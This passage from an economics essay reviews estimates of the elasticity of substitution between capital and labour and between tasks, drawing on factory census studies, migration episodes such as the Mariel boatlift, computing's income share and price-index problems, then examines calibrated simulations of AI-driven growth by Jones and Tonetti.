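Another approach uses wage differences that technology did not cause. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares American factories in high-wage and low-wage areas, using estimates from *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018). Factories in the same industry can buy machines at about the same price anywhere in the country, but they have to pay local wages.

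The data come from a census that covers more than 180,000 manufacturing plants every five years. Raval divides the country into commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work. The local wage is the average pay in a zone after removing the effects of education, experience and other personal characteristics, so that a town doesn't count as expensive just because its workers are highly trained. Raval then fits the equation

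log(capital costs / labour costs) = β × log(local wage) + controls,

where the controls include the plant's industry and age, and β equals σ − 1.

Suppose wages are 10 percent higher in one town than in another. If σ is 1, factories in the higher-wage town use 10 percent more capital per worker and divide their spending between capital and labour in the same proportions as factories in the other town. If σ is 0.4, they use only about 4 percent more capital per worker, so their ratio of capital costs to labour costs is nearly 6 percent lower. Raval found differences of about this size. The resulting estimates of σ for a plant range from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the census year.

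These are long-run estimates, because towns with high wages in 1990 mostly still had high wages in 2000, and factories had time to adapt. The main worry is that some towns have high wages because their factories use better technology. Raval therefore also predicted local wages from causes that should have little to do with factory technology. One is climate, since people accept lower pay in pleasant places. Another is national growth in non-manufacturing industries, which compete with factories for local workers. These estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing factories within the same firm gives somewhat higher values, around 0.55 to 0.65, though firms that pay similar wages everywhere would bias that result towards 1.

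Other studies of firms and plants mostly give similar estimates. Raval cites an estimate of 0.40 from long-run changes in the cost of capital at listed American firms, and one of 0.45 to 0.65 from Spanish manufacturers. An older study of American plants found an average of about 1, with values ranging from 0 to 2 across industries.

In the median industry in 1987, the ratio of capital costs to labour costs was 5.7 times as high at the 90th percentile of the factories as at the 10th. Local wages explain little of this spread. At σ = 0.4, wages would have to differ 18-fold to produce it, and Raval attributes much of it to lasting differences in technology. The wage differences used to estimate σ produce much smaller differences between factories, so σ has been tested only over a narrow range. At the same σ, even if wages were 50 percent higher in one town than in another, its factories would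 have only 18 percent more capital per worker.

### From factories to the whole sector

When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain customers from those that rely on people. Capital can therefore replace labour in the sector as a whole even if no factory changes its methods. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in one formula:

σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ of its plants + χ × ε.

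χ measures how much the plants differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if some use only machines and the others only people. ε measures how strongly production shifts between plants when their costs change. In 1987 the plants' σ averaged 0.43, χ about 0.1 and ε 2.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68 for a typical industry. Including shifts between industries raises this to 0.72 for all manufacturing. By 2007 the manufacturing figure had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less willing to switch between producers.

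The range usually quoted from this study, 0.5 to 0.7, therefore describes American manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval warn that it isn't directly comparable with estimates for the whole private sector. The cognitive work that AI can do best is mostly in offices, where the capital is computers and buildings. Nobody has run the same test on offices at this scale.

### What thousands of estimates add up to

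Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 if every study counts equally, which is close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. About three-quarters of the estimates are between 0 and 1, and 21 percent are above 1.

Gechert and colleagues argue that publication bias inflates this average. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to look for a mistake, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks perfectly publishable. If this happens often, imprecise estimates will be too high on average. They tested for it by fitting a straight line through all the estimates:

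estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error.

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Without bias, it should be unrelated to the size of the estimate. But estimates with a standard error of 0.5 average about 0.93, while a perfectly precise estimate would be 0.49. More elaborate corrections for bias give between 0.43 and 0.55.

Correcting for publication bias lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5. Lowering it further to 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti cite in support of their own choice, requires two judgements about method. The first is that differences between industries are better evidence than differences between countries, and the second is that a study should use information on firms' demand for capital as well as for labour. The second judgement matters because estimates based on the demand for capital average 0.4, while those based on the demand for labour average about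 twice as much. If firms behaved as the formula assumes, both should give the same σ, so the gap suggests a fault in the data or the formula. Gechert and colleagues call 0.3 their best guess rather than a definitive value, and their 95 percent interval extends up to 0.6.

Young describes a narrower review of 77 American studies, which concludes that plausible values run from 0.45 to 0.87. Although both ends of that range are below 1, a thousandfold workforce using today's machines would produce about twice today's output at 0.45 and 26 times at 0.87. A few prominent studies give higher values. Oberfield and Raval mention an estimate of 1.25, from differences in the price of capital across countries, and Thomas Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6. Most of the evidence is against values this high, but the identification problem makes it rash to rule them out.

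### Tasks and occupations

There is much less evidence on the elasticity between tasks. Government statistics record people's occupations, and a task such as checking an invoice has no published price or quantity. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, a value they trace to Humlum's 2019 study of three broad groups of occupations. They add that estimates range from below to above 1, and cite work on occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel for the higher values. No task is essential if the elasticity is above 1, so the disagreement is about whether weak links exist at all.

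Part of the gap may come from how finely each study divides up work. In the manufacturing data, customers switch easily between producers in the same industry (elasticities of 3 to 7) but much less readily between industries (about 1). So a finer division can raise the elasticity, but it can also lower it if it separates steps of the same job. For example, diners can choose one restaurant over another, but extra cooks in a restaurant can't make up for missing waiters. An elasticity between occupations may therefore be a poor guide to the elasticity between tasks within a job.

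Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on an indirect argument that the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. The argument gives no lower bound, so 0.3 is a judgement about how far below that bound the true value lies. The argument also assumes that every pair of tasks has the same elasticity. Data on capital and labour mainly compare the work machines do with the work people do. They are weak evidence on whether extra cognitive work can replace physical work, which is what matters if AI multiplies only cognitive work.

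Epoch AI's preferred elasticity of 10 describes how easily remote work and in-person work can replace each other. Epoch AI's pandemic evidence comes from a period when people did both kinds of work, and the main change was where they worked. This is some evidence that firms can reorganise jobs quickly, but weaker evidence about a world with hundreds of times as much remote work and no additional people to do the in-person work.

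### How much time firms have

Estimates of σ generally rise with the time firms have to adjust and with the number of ways they can do so. Oberfield and Raval's results for manufacturing show this:

| What can adjust | σ between capital and labour |
|---|---|
| An existing plant, in the short run | 0.21 |
| An existing plant, in the long run | 0.34 |
| Plants in an area, including those that open and close | 0.3 to 0.5 |
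| The whole sector, as customers switch producers | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| The whole sector, with new technology | between the previous row and 1 |

The first two rows come from following the same plants from one census to the next. The last row comes from a theoretical model in which higher wages encourage inventors to develop technology that suits the new prices. In that model, if σ starts below 1, invention can bring it closer to 1 but never past it.

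In theory, the gap between a plant's σ and the economy's can be much wider. Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can behave as if σ were 1 even if every plant has a σ of zero, meaning that it needs a fixed number of workers per machine. When wages rise, business moves to the plants that need the fewest workers. The result requires plants' productivity to follow a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. Oberfield and Raval list a 2005 paper by Charles Jones among later work that connects this distribution to the Cobb-Douglas function. The same logic can apply within a firm that knows many methods of production, because it can switch between them even if each one needs a fixed number of workers per machine.

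Oberfield and Raval measured how much plants differ instead of assuming a distribution, and found too little variety to raise σ to 1. But their measurements cover only the methods that factories were using. A firm with a hundred times the labour might revive methods that nobody uses today because they need too much labour, such as running each machine gently and repairing it constantly. Census data can't show how many such methods exist.

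The appropriate σ therefore depends on how fast the workforce grows. If labour multiplies within two or three years, the short-run values for existing plants are more relevant, and output stays close to its ceiling of about 1.5 times today's level. If the same increase takes several decades, customers, new firms and inventors have time to respond, and a σ near 1 is easier to defend.

### A constant σ is an assumption

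The CES function uses the same σ however plentiful labour becomes. To see how much this matters, it helps to compare it with the translog function, another standard formula, in which the logarithm of output depends on the logarithms of the inputs and on their squares and products. With σ = 0.5, a labour share of 60 percent and a fixed stock of machines, a translog function that matches the CES function as closely as possible near today's economy is

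log Y = 0.6 × log L − 0.12 × (log L)²,

with natural logarithms. The two formulas give these multiples of today's output:

| Labour | CES | Translog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| 100 times | 2.46 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 times | 2.50 | 0.21 |

The CES and translog functions would barely differ even after a tenfold increase in labour, but at a thousandfold the translog function has output falling by almost 80 percent. That is absurd, since firms could leave the extra workers idle. The CES figure of 2.50 looks sensible by comparison, but data from a doubling of labour would support both formulas equally well. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* describes how statisticians fit formulas to a small region of data and economic modellers then use them everywhere. A 1981 study found that replacing a CES function with a translog one substantially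 changed results away from the starting point.

There is also direct evidence that σ varies. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated it separately for factories with different ratios of capital costs to labour costs. It was close to zero for factories with the lowest ratios, highest near the middle, and slightly lower at the top. If the workforce grew a hundredfold and the stock of machines stayed the same, each worker would have far less equipment. If σ is below 1, wages would fall by an even larger proportion relative to the cost of capital, so the ratio of capital costs to labour costs would rise. Factories would then move towards the top of the range, where σ was only slightly below its peak. But the factories now at the top may be there because of what they make or how they make it, so other factories might not have the same σ if labour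 became abundant.

The elasticity also seems to differ between countries. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, an earlier version of their study, Oberfield and Raval (2014) found a substantially higher σ for manufacturing in less developed countries, where workers are plentiful relative to machines. In their formula, this would follow if factories there differ more from one another, so that production can shift more between them. Neither result settles whether σ would rise or fall as AI workers multiplied.

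Technology may change σ as well. In *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, Feder (2026) studies 32 rich and middle-income countries from 1994 to 2019 and treats changes in substitution as a separate effect of technical change on GDP. If AI makes it easier to redesign machines and jobs around each other, an estimate from before AI would be out of date even for small changes in inputs.

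### What an estimate can support at a hundredfold

In Young's data, capital per unit of labour rose about 1.8-fold in 34 years. Multiplying the workforce by 100 while keeping today's stock of machines would cut it by 99 percent. In logarithms, that change is eight times as large as the one in the data, and in the opposite direction. Oberfield and Raval define their σ as the response to a small change in prices, and deliberately avoid deriving a production function for large changes.

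Larger price differences would not help much, because input ratios hardly respond to prices when σ is low. At σ = 0.5, firms would use 100 times as much labour per machine only if wages fell 10,000-fold relative to the cost of machines, a far larger fall than any labour market has seen. To observe a 100-fold change in labour per machine, economists would need a case in which the quantity of an input itself jumped.

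The estimates are good enough to predict output within a fairly narrow range if the workforce doubles. If it grows a hundredfold, they indicate that output would probably rise much less than a hundredfold until the capital stock had grown, but they can't show whether output would double or rise tenfold before then.

For capital and labour, this uncertainty shrinks as firms build machines. In the earlier Solow calculation with Cobb-Douglas production, capital per worker recovers to 14 percent of today's level after ten years and 38 percent after 25, much closer to ratios that economists have observed. At σ = 0.5 it recovers more slowly, reaching only about 6 percent after 25 years. But if AI multiplies cognitive work a hundredfold and robots don't do the same for physical work, the imbalance between the two lasts, and forecasts continue to depend on the elasticity between tasks, for which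 there is the least evidence.

The most useful new evidence would be firms' records of what they pay for AI and how they divide each task between AI and people. Modellers could use these records to estimate the elasticity of substitution that they now assume. If the cost of AI work on a task falls tenfold relative to wages, and firms respond by using about three times as much of it per hour of human work, the elasticity on that task is about 0.5. If they use 100 times as much, it is 2. But AI also improves as it gets cheaper, so the identification problem returns, because firms may be using more AI for either reason. Researchers would need price differences with some other cause, such as a tax or a supplier's discount that reached some firms before others.

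To estimate the elasticity between tasks, the same records would also have to cover the work that AI doesn't do. For example, if diagnosis and paperwork are complements to physical care, a hospital that gets nearly free help with them should see nurses and scanners become a larger share of its costs. For capital and labour, the closest existing parallel to a sudden abundance of workers may be a factory that goes from one shift a day to three. Its workforce roughly triples while its machines stay the same, which is a larger change than any in the wage studies but far short of a hundredfold increase.

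## Historical cases of a sudden or very large rise in one input

A wave of migration changes the number of workers directly, so economists don't have to infer the effect of extra labour from small differences in wages. The most useful waves followed political decisions abroad, because refugees leave when their government lets them. Other migrants usually choose places where wages are already rising, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

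### Miami, 1980

In 1980 Fidel Castro allowed Cubans to leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 left, mostly for Miami, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Maybe Cuban refugees did hurt unskilled Miamians after all*. The city's labour force grew by about 7 percent within months. The increase was larger among low-paid workers because many of the newcomers had little schooling. The economist Michael Clemens, quoted in *CPS and Marial Boatlift* (2017), puts the increase at 20 percent for the least skilled.

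With fixed capital and a 60 percent labour share, 7 percent more labour should raise output by about 4 percent, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. The average wage should fall by 2.7 percent if σ is 1 (Cobb-Douglas) and by 5.4 percent if it is 0.5. Effects this small are hard to detect in one city, especially as the United States went through two recessions between 1980 and 1982. Economists have mostly argued about wages, because a 4 percent change in a city's output would be even harder to trace to the boatlift.

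Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with four other American cities between 1979 and 1985 and found that the boatlift had virtually no effect on the wages of non-Cuban workers and did not raise unemployment among less-skilled workers. Even Cubans who had come earlier were not much worse off. Card suggested that Miami's clothing factories and farms had absorbed the newcomers. A city can take in more workers by expanding the industries that use a lot of labour, just as a manufacturing sector can when customers switch to its more labour-intensive plants.

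In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, Borjas (2015) objected that Card had averaged over too many kinds of worker. At least 60 percent of the arrivals had not finished high school, so Borjas looked only at Miami's high school dropouts and found that their wages had fallen by 10 to 30 percent. His *Still More on Mariel* adds that these wages had fully recovered by 1990. The recovery is consistent with firms gradually adding equipment, though workers may also have moved away or changed jobs.

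*The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave* (Peri and Yasenov, 2019) compared Miami with a combination of cities whose labour markets had followed Miami's most closely before 1980, and found no significant difference in the wages of non-Cuban dropouts. According to Bruegel's *Mariel Boatlift Controversy*, Borjas objected that the sample included workers aged 16 to 18, most of whom were still at school and so were not dropouts.

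Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then found a possible flaw in the survey behind Borjas's result, and Clemens described it in a post for the Center for Global Development. After 1980, the survey covered more low-wage black workers, which could make average pay seem to fall even if nobody's pay had changed. Borjas's effect is three times as large in one of the survey's two sets of wage data as in the other, and the increase in coverage of black workers is also three times as large in that set. Borjas replied that the fall remains after adjusting for race.

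The match between the two ratios makes Clemens and Hunt's explanation quite persuasive, but the samples are small and the dispute continues. Borjas's estimates imply that 1 percent more workers lower the wage of the affected group by 0.5 to 1.5 percent. If the same elasticities held for a hundredfold increase, the wage would fall to between a tenth and a thousandth of its starting level. Card's result implies that it would not change. Nobody in the dispute proposed such an extrapolation, and evidence from one 20 percent increase can't support it.

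### Israel in the 1990s

More than 710,000 people moved to Israel from the former Soviet Union between the end of 1989 and 1997, according to *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (Cohen and Hsieh, 2000). The working-age population grew by 15 percent. This time the shock affected the whole country, so Cohen and Hsieh compared what happened with the predictions of a standard growth model closely related to the Solow model.

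If capital had stayed fixed, 15 percent more labour would have raised Israeli output by nearly 9 percent. Wages would have fallen by 5 percent under Cobb-Douglas and by 11 percent at σ = 0.5, while the rental rate on capital would have risen by 9 and 18 percent respectively. Cohen and Hsieh found that the average wages of native Israelis did fall and the return to capital did rise in 1990 and 1991, when immigration peaked. The higher return led to an investment boom, and by 1997 both wages and the return to capital were back at their earlier levels.

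This is the clearest historical example of the capital adjustment in the Solow model, but the adjustment was fairly cheap. If the capital stock equals 3.5 years of output, equipping 15 percent more workers takes investment worth about half a year's output. Israel also borrowed much of the money abroad, according to the economics site VoxEU, so its supply of capital was highly elastic. The world has no outside lender, so equipping a global workforce of AI systems would have to wait until the world had saved enough itself.

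New technology may also have helped Israel absorb the immigrants. *Technology, Trade, and Adjustment to Immigration in Israel* notes that most research had found little evidence that they pushed wages down, even though they were numerous and highly educated. It attributes much of the adjustment to production methods then spreading around the world, which increased demand for educated workers. If that is right, Israel would have absorbed an equally large group of unskilled workers less easily.

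The 15 percent is also only a rough measure of effective labour. VoxEU cites a finding that highly skilled immigrants' wages grew by 8 percent a year in their first ten years, more than doubling, partly because the immigrants gained local experience and changed occupations. Firms may similarly have extra labour from AI systems before they find the best jobs for it.

### A doubling of the global labour force

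The largest sudden increase came when China, India and the former Soviet bloc joined the world market in the late twentieth century. The economist Richard Freeman called it the great doubling. By his estimate, the global economy had about 3 billion workers in 2000 and would have had about 1.5 billion without these countries. They brought relatively little useful capital, so capital per worker was only about 60 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

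If all workers had been interchangeable, a fall of that size would have lowered wages by 18 percent and raised the rental rate on capital by 36 percent under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.5, wages would have fallen by 38 percent and the rental rate would have risen by 73 percent. Real interest rates instead fell over the next two decades, possibly because China saved so much. Economists can't tell how far the formulas were wrong, because every large economy took part in the change, leaving none for comparison, and because computers and the internet were spreading at the same time.

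The doubling also overstates the increase in labour. The 1.5 billion people were already working, on Chinese farms and in Soviet factories, and the change was in who could hire them or buy their products. Many produced far less per hour than workers in rich countries, so effective labour rose by much less than the headcount. Freeman's doubling is therefore better evidence about the effects of opening up trade than about the effects of adding workers.

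The table compares these cases with an AI workforce. The last column gives the investment, in years of initial output, needed to provide each new worker with as much capital as an existing worker has, if the new workers bring none.

| Case | Rise in the number of workers | Doublings | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, 1980 | 7 percent | 0.1 | 0.2 years |
| Israel, 1989–1997 | 15 percent | 0.2 | 0.5 years |
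| World market, by 2000 | about 100 percent | 1 | 3.5 years |
| Hundredfold workforce | 9,900 percent | 6.6 | about 350 years |
| Thousandfold workforce | 99,900 percent | 10 | about 3,500 years |

Israel needed several years to absorb a wave of immigration that increased its workforce by 15 percent. A hundredfold increase would require 33 such waves, each adding 15 percent to the already enlarged workforce.

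### Is AI like a wave of new workers?

Moll and Imas argue that AI differs from a sudden addition of a million workers to the economy. Their conditions for double-digit growth include rapid automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, buyers for the output, and investment by firms to produce it. The spending condition fails if much of the spending goes to messy jobs, to services that people want from another person, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs.

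Immigrants meet most of these conditions without any planning. A million immigrants would include nurses, roofers and cooks, and those who couldn't find work in one trade could try another. They would also rent homes and buy food, so demand would grow along with production. An AI system that works only through a screen can't do physical jobs. It is more like a wave of immigrants whose visas restrict them to office work, and existing office workers would face most of the competition. The boatlift is a closer parallel to this than Israel is, because its newcomers were concentrated in one part of the labour market. Economists disagree about the effects of even a 20 percent increase there.

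The case for treating AI as new workers assumes that AI can do whole jobs, including physical ones. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI workers to have advantages that no group of immigrants has. A firm can copy its best-performing system instead of hiring people of varying ability, and it can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Firms can also keep adding AI workers for as long as the returns cover the cost, whereas a wave of migration ends.

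Early on, AI may not add many more workers than past migrations did. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware then in existence could simulate at most 100 million workers, or about 3 percent of the world's workforce. That is a smaller proportion than the boatlift added in Miami. If AI can do whole jobs, migration is a reasonable guide to the effects of an AI workforce of that size. For a hundredfold increase, migration mainly provides evidence that scarce capital raises returns and attracts investment.

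### Computing, an input that grew millions of times over

Within a single working life, computing has grown far more than research effort or the world's population. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the number of transistors per chip has risen by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s, which is between 25 and 26 doublings.

The production of computers also became far more efficient. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, TFP in the American computer and electronics industry grew 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, which multiplied it about 47-fold. TFP growth in American private business as a whole has averaged 1.2 percent a year since 1950, which would raise TFP by 43 percent in thirty years. Because of Baumol effects, rapid productivity growth in one industry need not speed up growth in the rest of the economy. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes a reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report who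 describes an extreme case in which productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, and overall growth eventually falls to zero.

The share of American business income going to computers, which rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti treat the fall as evidence that σ is below 1. In a CES function, if C is the amount of computing and Y is output, the share is proportional to

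(C/Y)^((σ−1)/σ).

As computing becomes more plentiful, the share falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, but would grow if σ were above 1.

However, the share may have fallen too little to support a σ as low as 0.3. Suppose computing relative to output has risen a thousandfold since 2000, which is a cautious assumption if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. At σ = 0.5, the share would then have dropped from 4.3 percent to 0.004 percent. For it to fall only to 3.0 percent, σ would have to be about 0.95. Starting from a share of 4.3 percent, unlimited computing would raise output by 1.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and would more than double it at σ = 0.95.

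In Jones and Tonetti's task model, the small fall could be consistent with a low σ if computers also took over new tasks, because each new task adds to their share of income and offsets some of the fall. If all tasks are equally important, computers would have to do about 26 times as many tasks as in 2000 at σ = 0.5, and about 110 times as many at σ = 0.3. The larger figure is hard to believe, since it implies that computers did less than 1 percent of tasks in 2000. But a thousand times the transistors may not provide a thousand times the useful computing. For example, a new laptop may not open a document much faster than a far less powerful old one.

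Computers' share rose in the late 1990s, but with a constant σ below 1 and a fixed set of tasks, it should have fallen then too. Over a longer period it must have risen from zero, because there were once no computers. The record therefore supports Jones and Tonetti on the direction of the effect since 2000, but σ could be almost anywhere below 1, depending on how many tasks computers took over.

### Did computers replace workers or help them?

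Even a precise estimate of σ for computing might not apply to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes left growth in rich countries at around 2 percent a year per person, and that most new technologies will do the same. They think AI could be an exception because none of those earlier technologies could replace human labour in most tasks. Computing multiplied while the people who decided what to compute remained scarce, and in a weak-links model extra computing should add little under those conditions.

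Jones and Tonetti would describe the same history slightly differently. In their model, computers take over some tasks but don't make people better at the tasks they still do alone. Because tasks are complements, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Jones gives radiologists as an example. Reading scans is only part of their job, so there are now more of them, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training them. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, whose entire job AI could automate.

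Coey suggests that the distinction between AI helping people and replacing them may be wrong for some tasks, because people and AI often produce the work together. If so, better AI would raise people's productivity on the tasks that limit output. Models in which each task is done either by a person or by a machine would then underestimate the gains.

Jones and Tonetti's own history of automation gives some support to the view that computing is a poor guide to AI. They calculate that if machines had improved as they did but had never been used for tasks that people still did in 1950, TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The estimate depends on their choice of σ = 0.3 and on a record of automated tasks that they compiled by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call heroic. If it is roughly right, most of the gain came from using machines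 for more tasks, and little came from better machines for the same tasks. The 50-million-fold rise in transistors is then a good guide to AI only if AI stays within a limited set of tasks rather than continually taking on new ones.

### What "100 times the GDP" would mean

Growth is hard to measure when one part of the economy expands this much. Statisticians can't add haircuts to microchips, so they add up what people spend and divide by a price index. Different indexes give similar growth estimates when prices change slowly, but the estimate depends heavily on the index when a price collapses.

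Lighting is the classic example. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated the price of light itself, rather than of the things that produce it, back to Babylonian times. Over almost two centuries from the start of the nineteenth, traditional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and so understated the growth in its output by the same factor. The error is a little under 4 percent a year.

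A price index can be this wrong even when the arithmetic is done carefully. Suppose a candle costs a dollar, and a new bulb costs the same but gives a hundred times as much light. If statisticians follow the price of candles until the bulb appears, and the price of bulbs from then on, they will record no change in price, even though a dollar now buys a hundred times as much light. Lighting went through several such changes over two centuries.

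Lighting is a small part of most budgets, so this error alone would hardly change total GDP. If lighting made up 1 percent of spending, correcting the index would add about 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth. But because other products also changed radically, Nordhaus concluded that official statistics may have substantially understated growth in real wages and output since the Industrial Revolution.

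Better data would not remove the whole difficulty. Imagine an economy that spends half its income on cognitive work and half on everything else, with σ = 0.5 between the two. Cognitive output then rises a thousandfold while everything else stays the same. Even with perfect records of every price and quantity, statisticians could report any of these results:

| Method | Measured rise in total output |
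|---|---|
| Value everything at the old prices | 500 times |
| Value everything at the new prices | 0.1 percent |
| Take the geometric mean of the two | 22 times |
| Take that mean each year and multiply the yearly results, if cognitive output doubles every year for ten years | 2.1 times |

A thousandfold increase in cognitive work would be worth a great deal at the old prices, when such work is expensive, but would add almost nothing at the new prices, when it is nearly free. The same is true of chips. If a chip cost $50 in the 1970s, a modern one would be worth $2.5 billion at the old price per transistor, far more than anyone would pay for a phone component.

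American statisticians use the last method in the table, which gives an answer close to the CES function's figure of 2.0. The production-function results for a hundredfold workforce are therefore closest to what a yearly chained index would show if the change came gradually. If the whole thousandfold rise came in a single year, the official method would give a 22-fold increase in GDP, although the economy ended up in the same place. Defining explosive growth as 30 percent a year means relying on an index that becomes less reliable as growth speeds up.

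Erdil and Besiroglu think mismeasurement is unlikely to hide an AI-driven explosion. They note that early estimates of GDP in the large rich economies don't differ systematically from later revisions. They also cite an estimate that including free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. The comparison with revisions is weak evidence, because revisions mostly apply the same methods to better data and so can't reveal the kind of error Nordhaus found. Moll and Imas are more cautious and expect GDP to miss part of the benefit people get from AI.

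Physical quantities avoid some of these problems. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest energy use and chip production as other signs of an explosion, and one could add the number of homes built or patients treated. A hundredfold rise in electricity generation means the same thing whatever happens to prices. But no single physical quantity can represent the whole economy, and a forecast of a hundredfold rise in GDP is hard to check unless the forecaster states which prices to use.

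## Calibrated simulations of AI and growth

Calibrated simulations model production, investment and research together, year by year, so they give results for specific years. Three recent models give growth rates for the next few years ranging from barely above today's 2 percent to more than 20 percent.

### Extending the history of automation

Jones and Tonetti's simulation produces the slowest growth. They run their task model forward with its elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. In the March 2026 version, new ideas make both machines and people better at their tasks, but people improve much more slowly. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, which leads to more ideas and more automation.

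While this loop runs, the economy always invests 20 percent of its output and spends a constant share on research, and its population grows 1 percent a year. The list of tasks never changes, so a new technology can only provide a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to the ox-drawn plough and later to the satellite-guided tractor.

The speed of the loop depends on how much faster machines improve than people. Nobody can observe this directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from the accounts of American private business since 1950. By their estimate, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. This concentrated people on fewer tasks, which at σ = 0.3 raises the productivity of labour in the CES formula by 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percent a year. The accounts show growth of only 2.3 percent, so the remainder, for people getting better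 at individual tasks and for all other sources, is −0.1 percent. Machines, which earned 35 percent of income, must therefore explain the whole of TFP growth:

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × gap.

Allowing for rounding, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer and electronics industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

The 1.7 percent figure is based on estimates that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. They had its research tool list tasks that each industry had needed all along and that people could in principle do, then estimate what fraction of each task was automated in each decade. The unweighted average for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The published instructions for the motor industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated a task, presumably because they were adapted from the instructions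 for agriculture.

In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the key "weak link" in their results. Their robustness check found that if the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, so machines might have improved barely faster than people.

The first of two simulations treats AI as a continuation of history, with machines still improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the paper's introduction, but the plotted path reaches 2.5 percent around 2060 and 2.9 percent around 2080. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

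Automation may not explain all of this small acceleration. To match past growth, the simulation includes an unexplained drag of 0.6 percentage points a year, which slowly fades to zero. Its disappearance alone could raise growth from 2.0 to about 2.6 percent.

In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation begins in 2020, but actual growth did not jump to 4.2 percent that year, so 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving like computers.

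The estimates are still changing. Output in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January version, 13 percent in the March version, and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. The fast run is less stable. Between March and May, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 to 13.0 percent, and income in 2050 rose from about 7 times its trend level to more than 23 times. Small changes in parameters have large effects when a model is close to exploding. The estimate of how much past growth depended on automation has also varied. It was essentially all of TFP growth in January and 87 percent in March, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk given between those two versions, puts automation's contribution at around half.

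### Why the acceleration takes so long

Jones and Tonetti use a measure of increasing returns, Φ, to summarise the strength of the loop. It applies to the intermediate case, in which machines get closer and closer to doing every task but never do them all. If output and research spending both rise by 1 percent, the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a percent, because the model sets λ at 1 and φ at −2. Each 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13 percent more productive in the first run and 9.96 percent in the second.

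The machine term gets a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run share of income (36 percent) divided by labour's (64 percent). The division accounts for the part of the extra output that goes into more machines. The results are

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95 for private business,

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06 for computers.

When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. For Φ = 0.95 and n = 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. This rate is odd for a simulation meant to continue historical growth, but the economy approaches it so slowly that it hardly affects the results for this century. The rate is also sensitive to Φ, and would be 9 percent with a Φ of 0.90 and 49 percent with a Φ of 0.98.

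When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. A simplified equation in the paper's appendix puts the explosion

1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

years ahead. For computers this is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40, because the remaining human tasks hold the economy back in the meantime. With Φ at 1.05 and initial growth of 2 percent, the same equation gives 1,000 years. In theory, crossing 1 separates steady growth from an explosion, but an economy slightly above 1 would look much like one slightly below it for many generations.

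This also puts σ in perspective. Jones and Tonetti offer the approximation

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3,

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 moves Φ from about 1 to 1.3. Growth then explodes, but by the same rough equation not for some 170 years. Raising x to 4 while leaving σ at 0.3 gives the computer run, with a Φ of about 2 and much faster initial growth.

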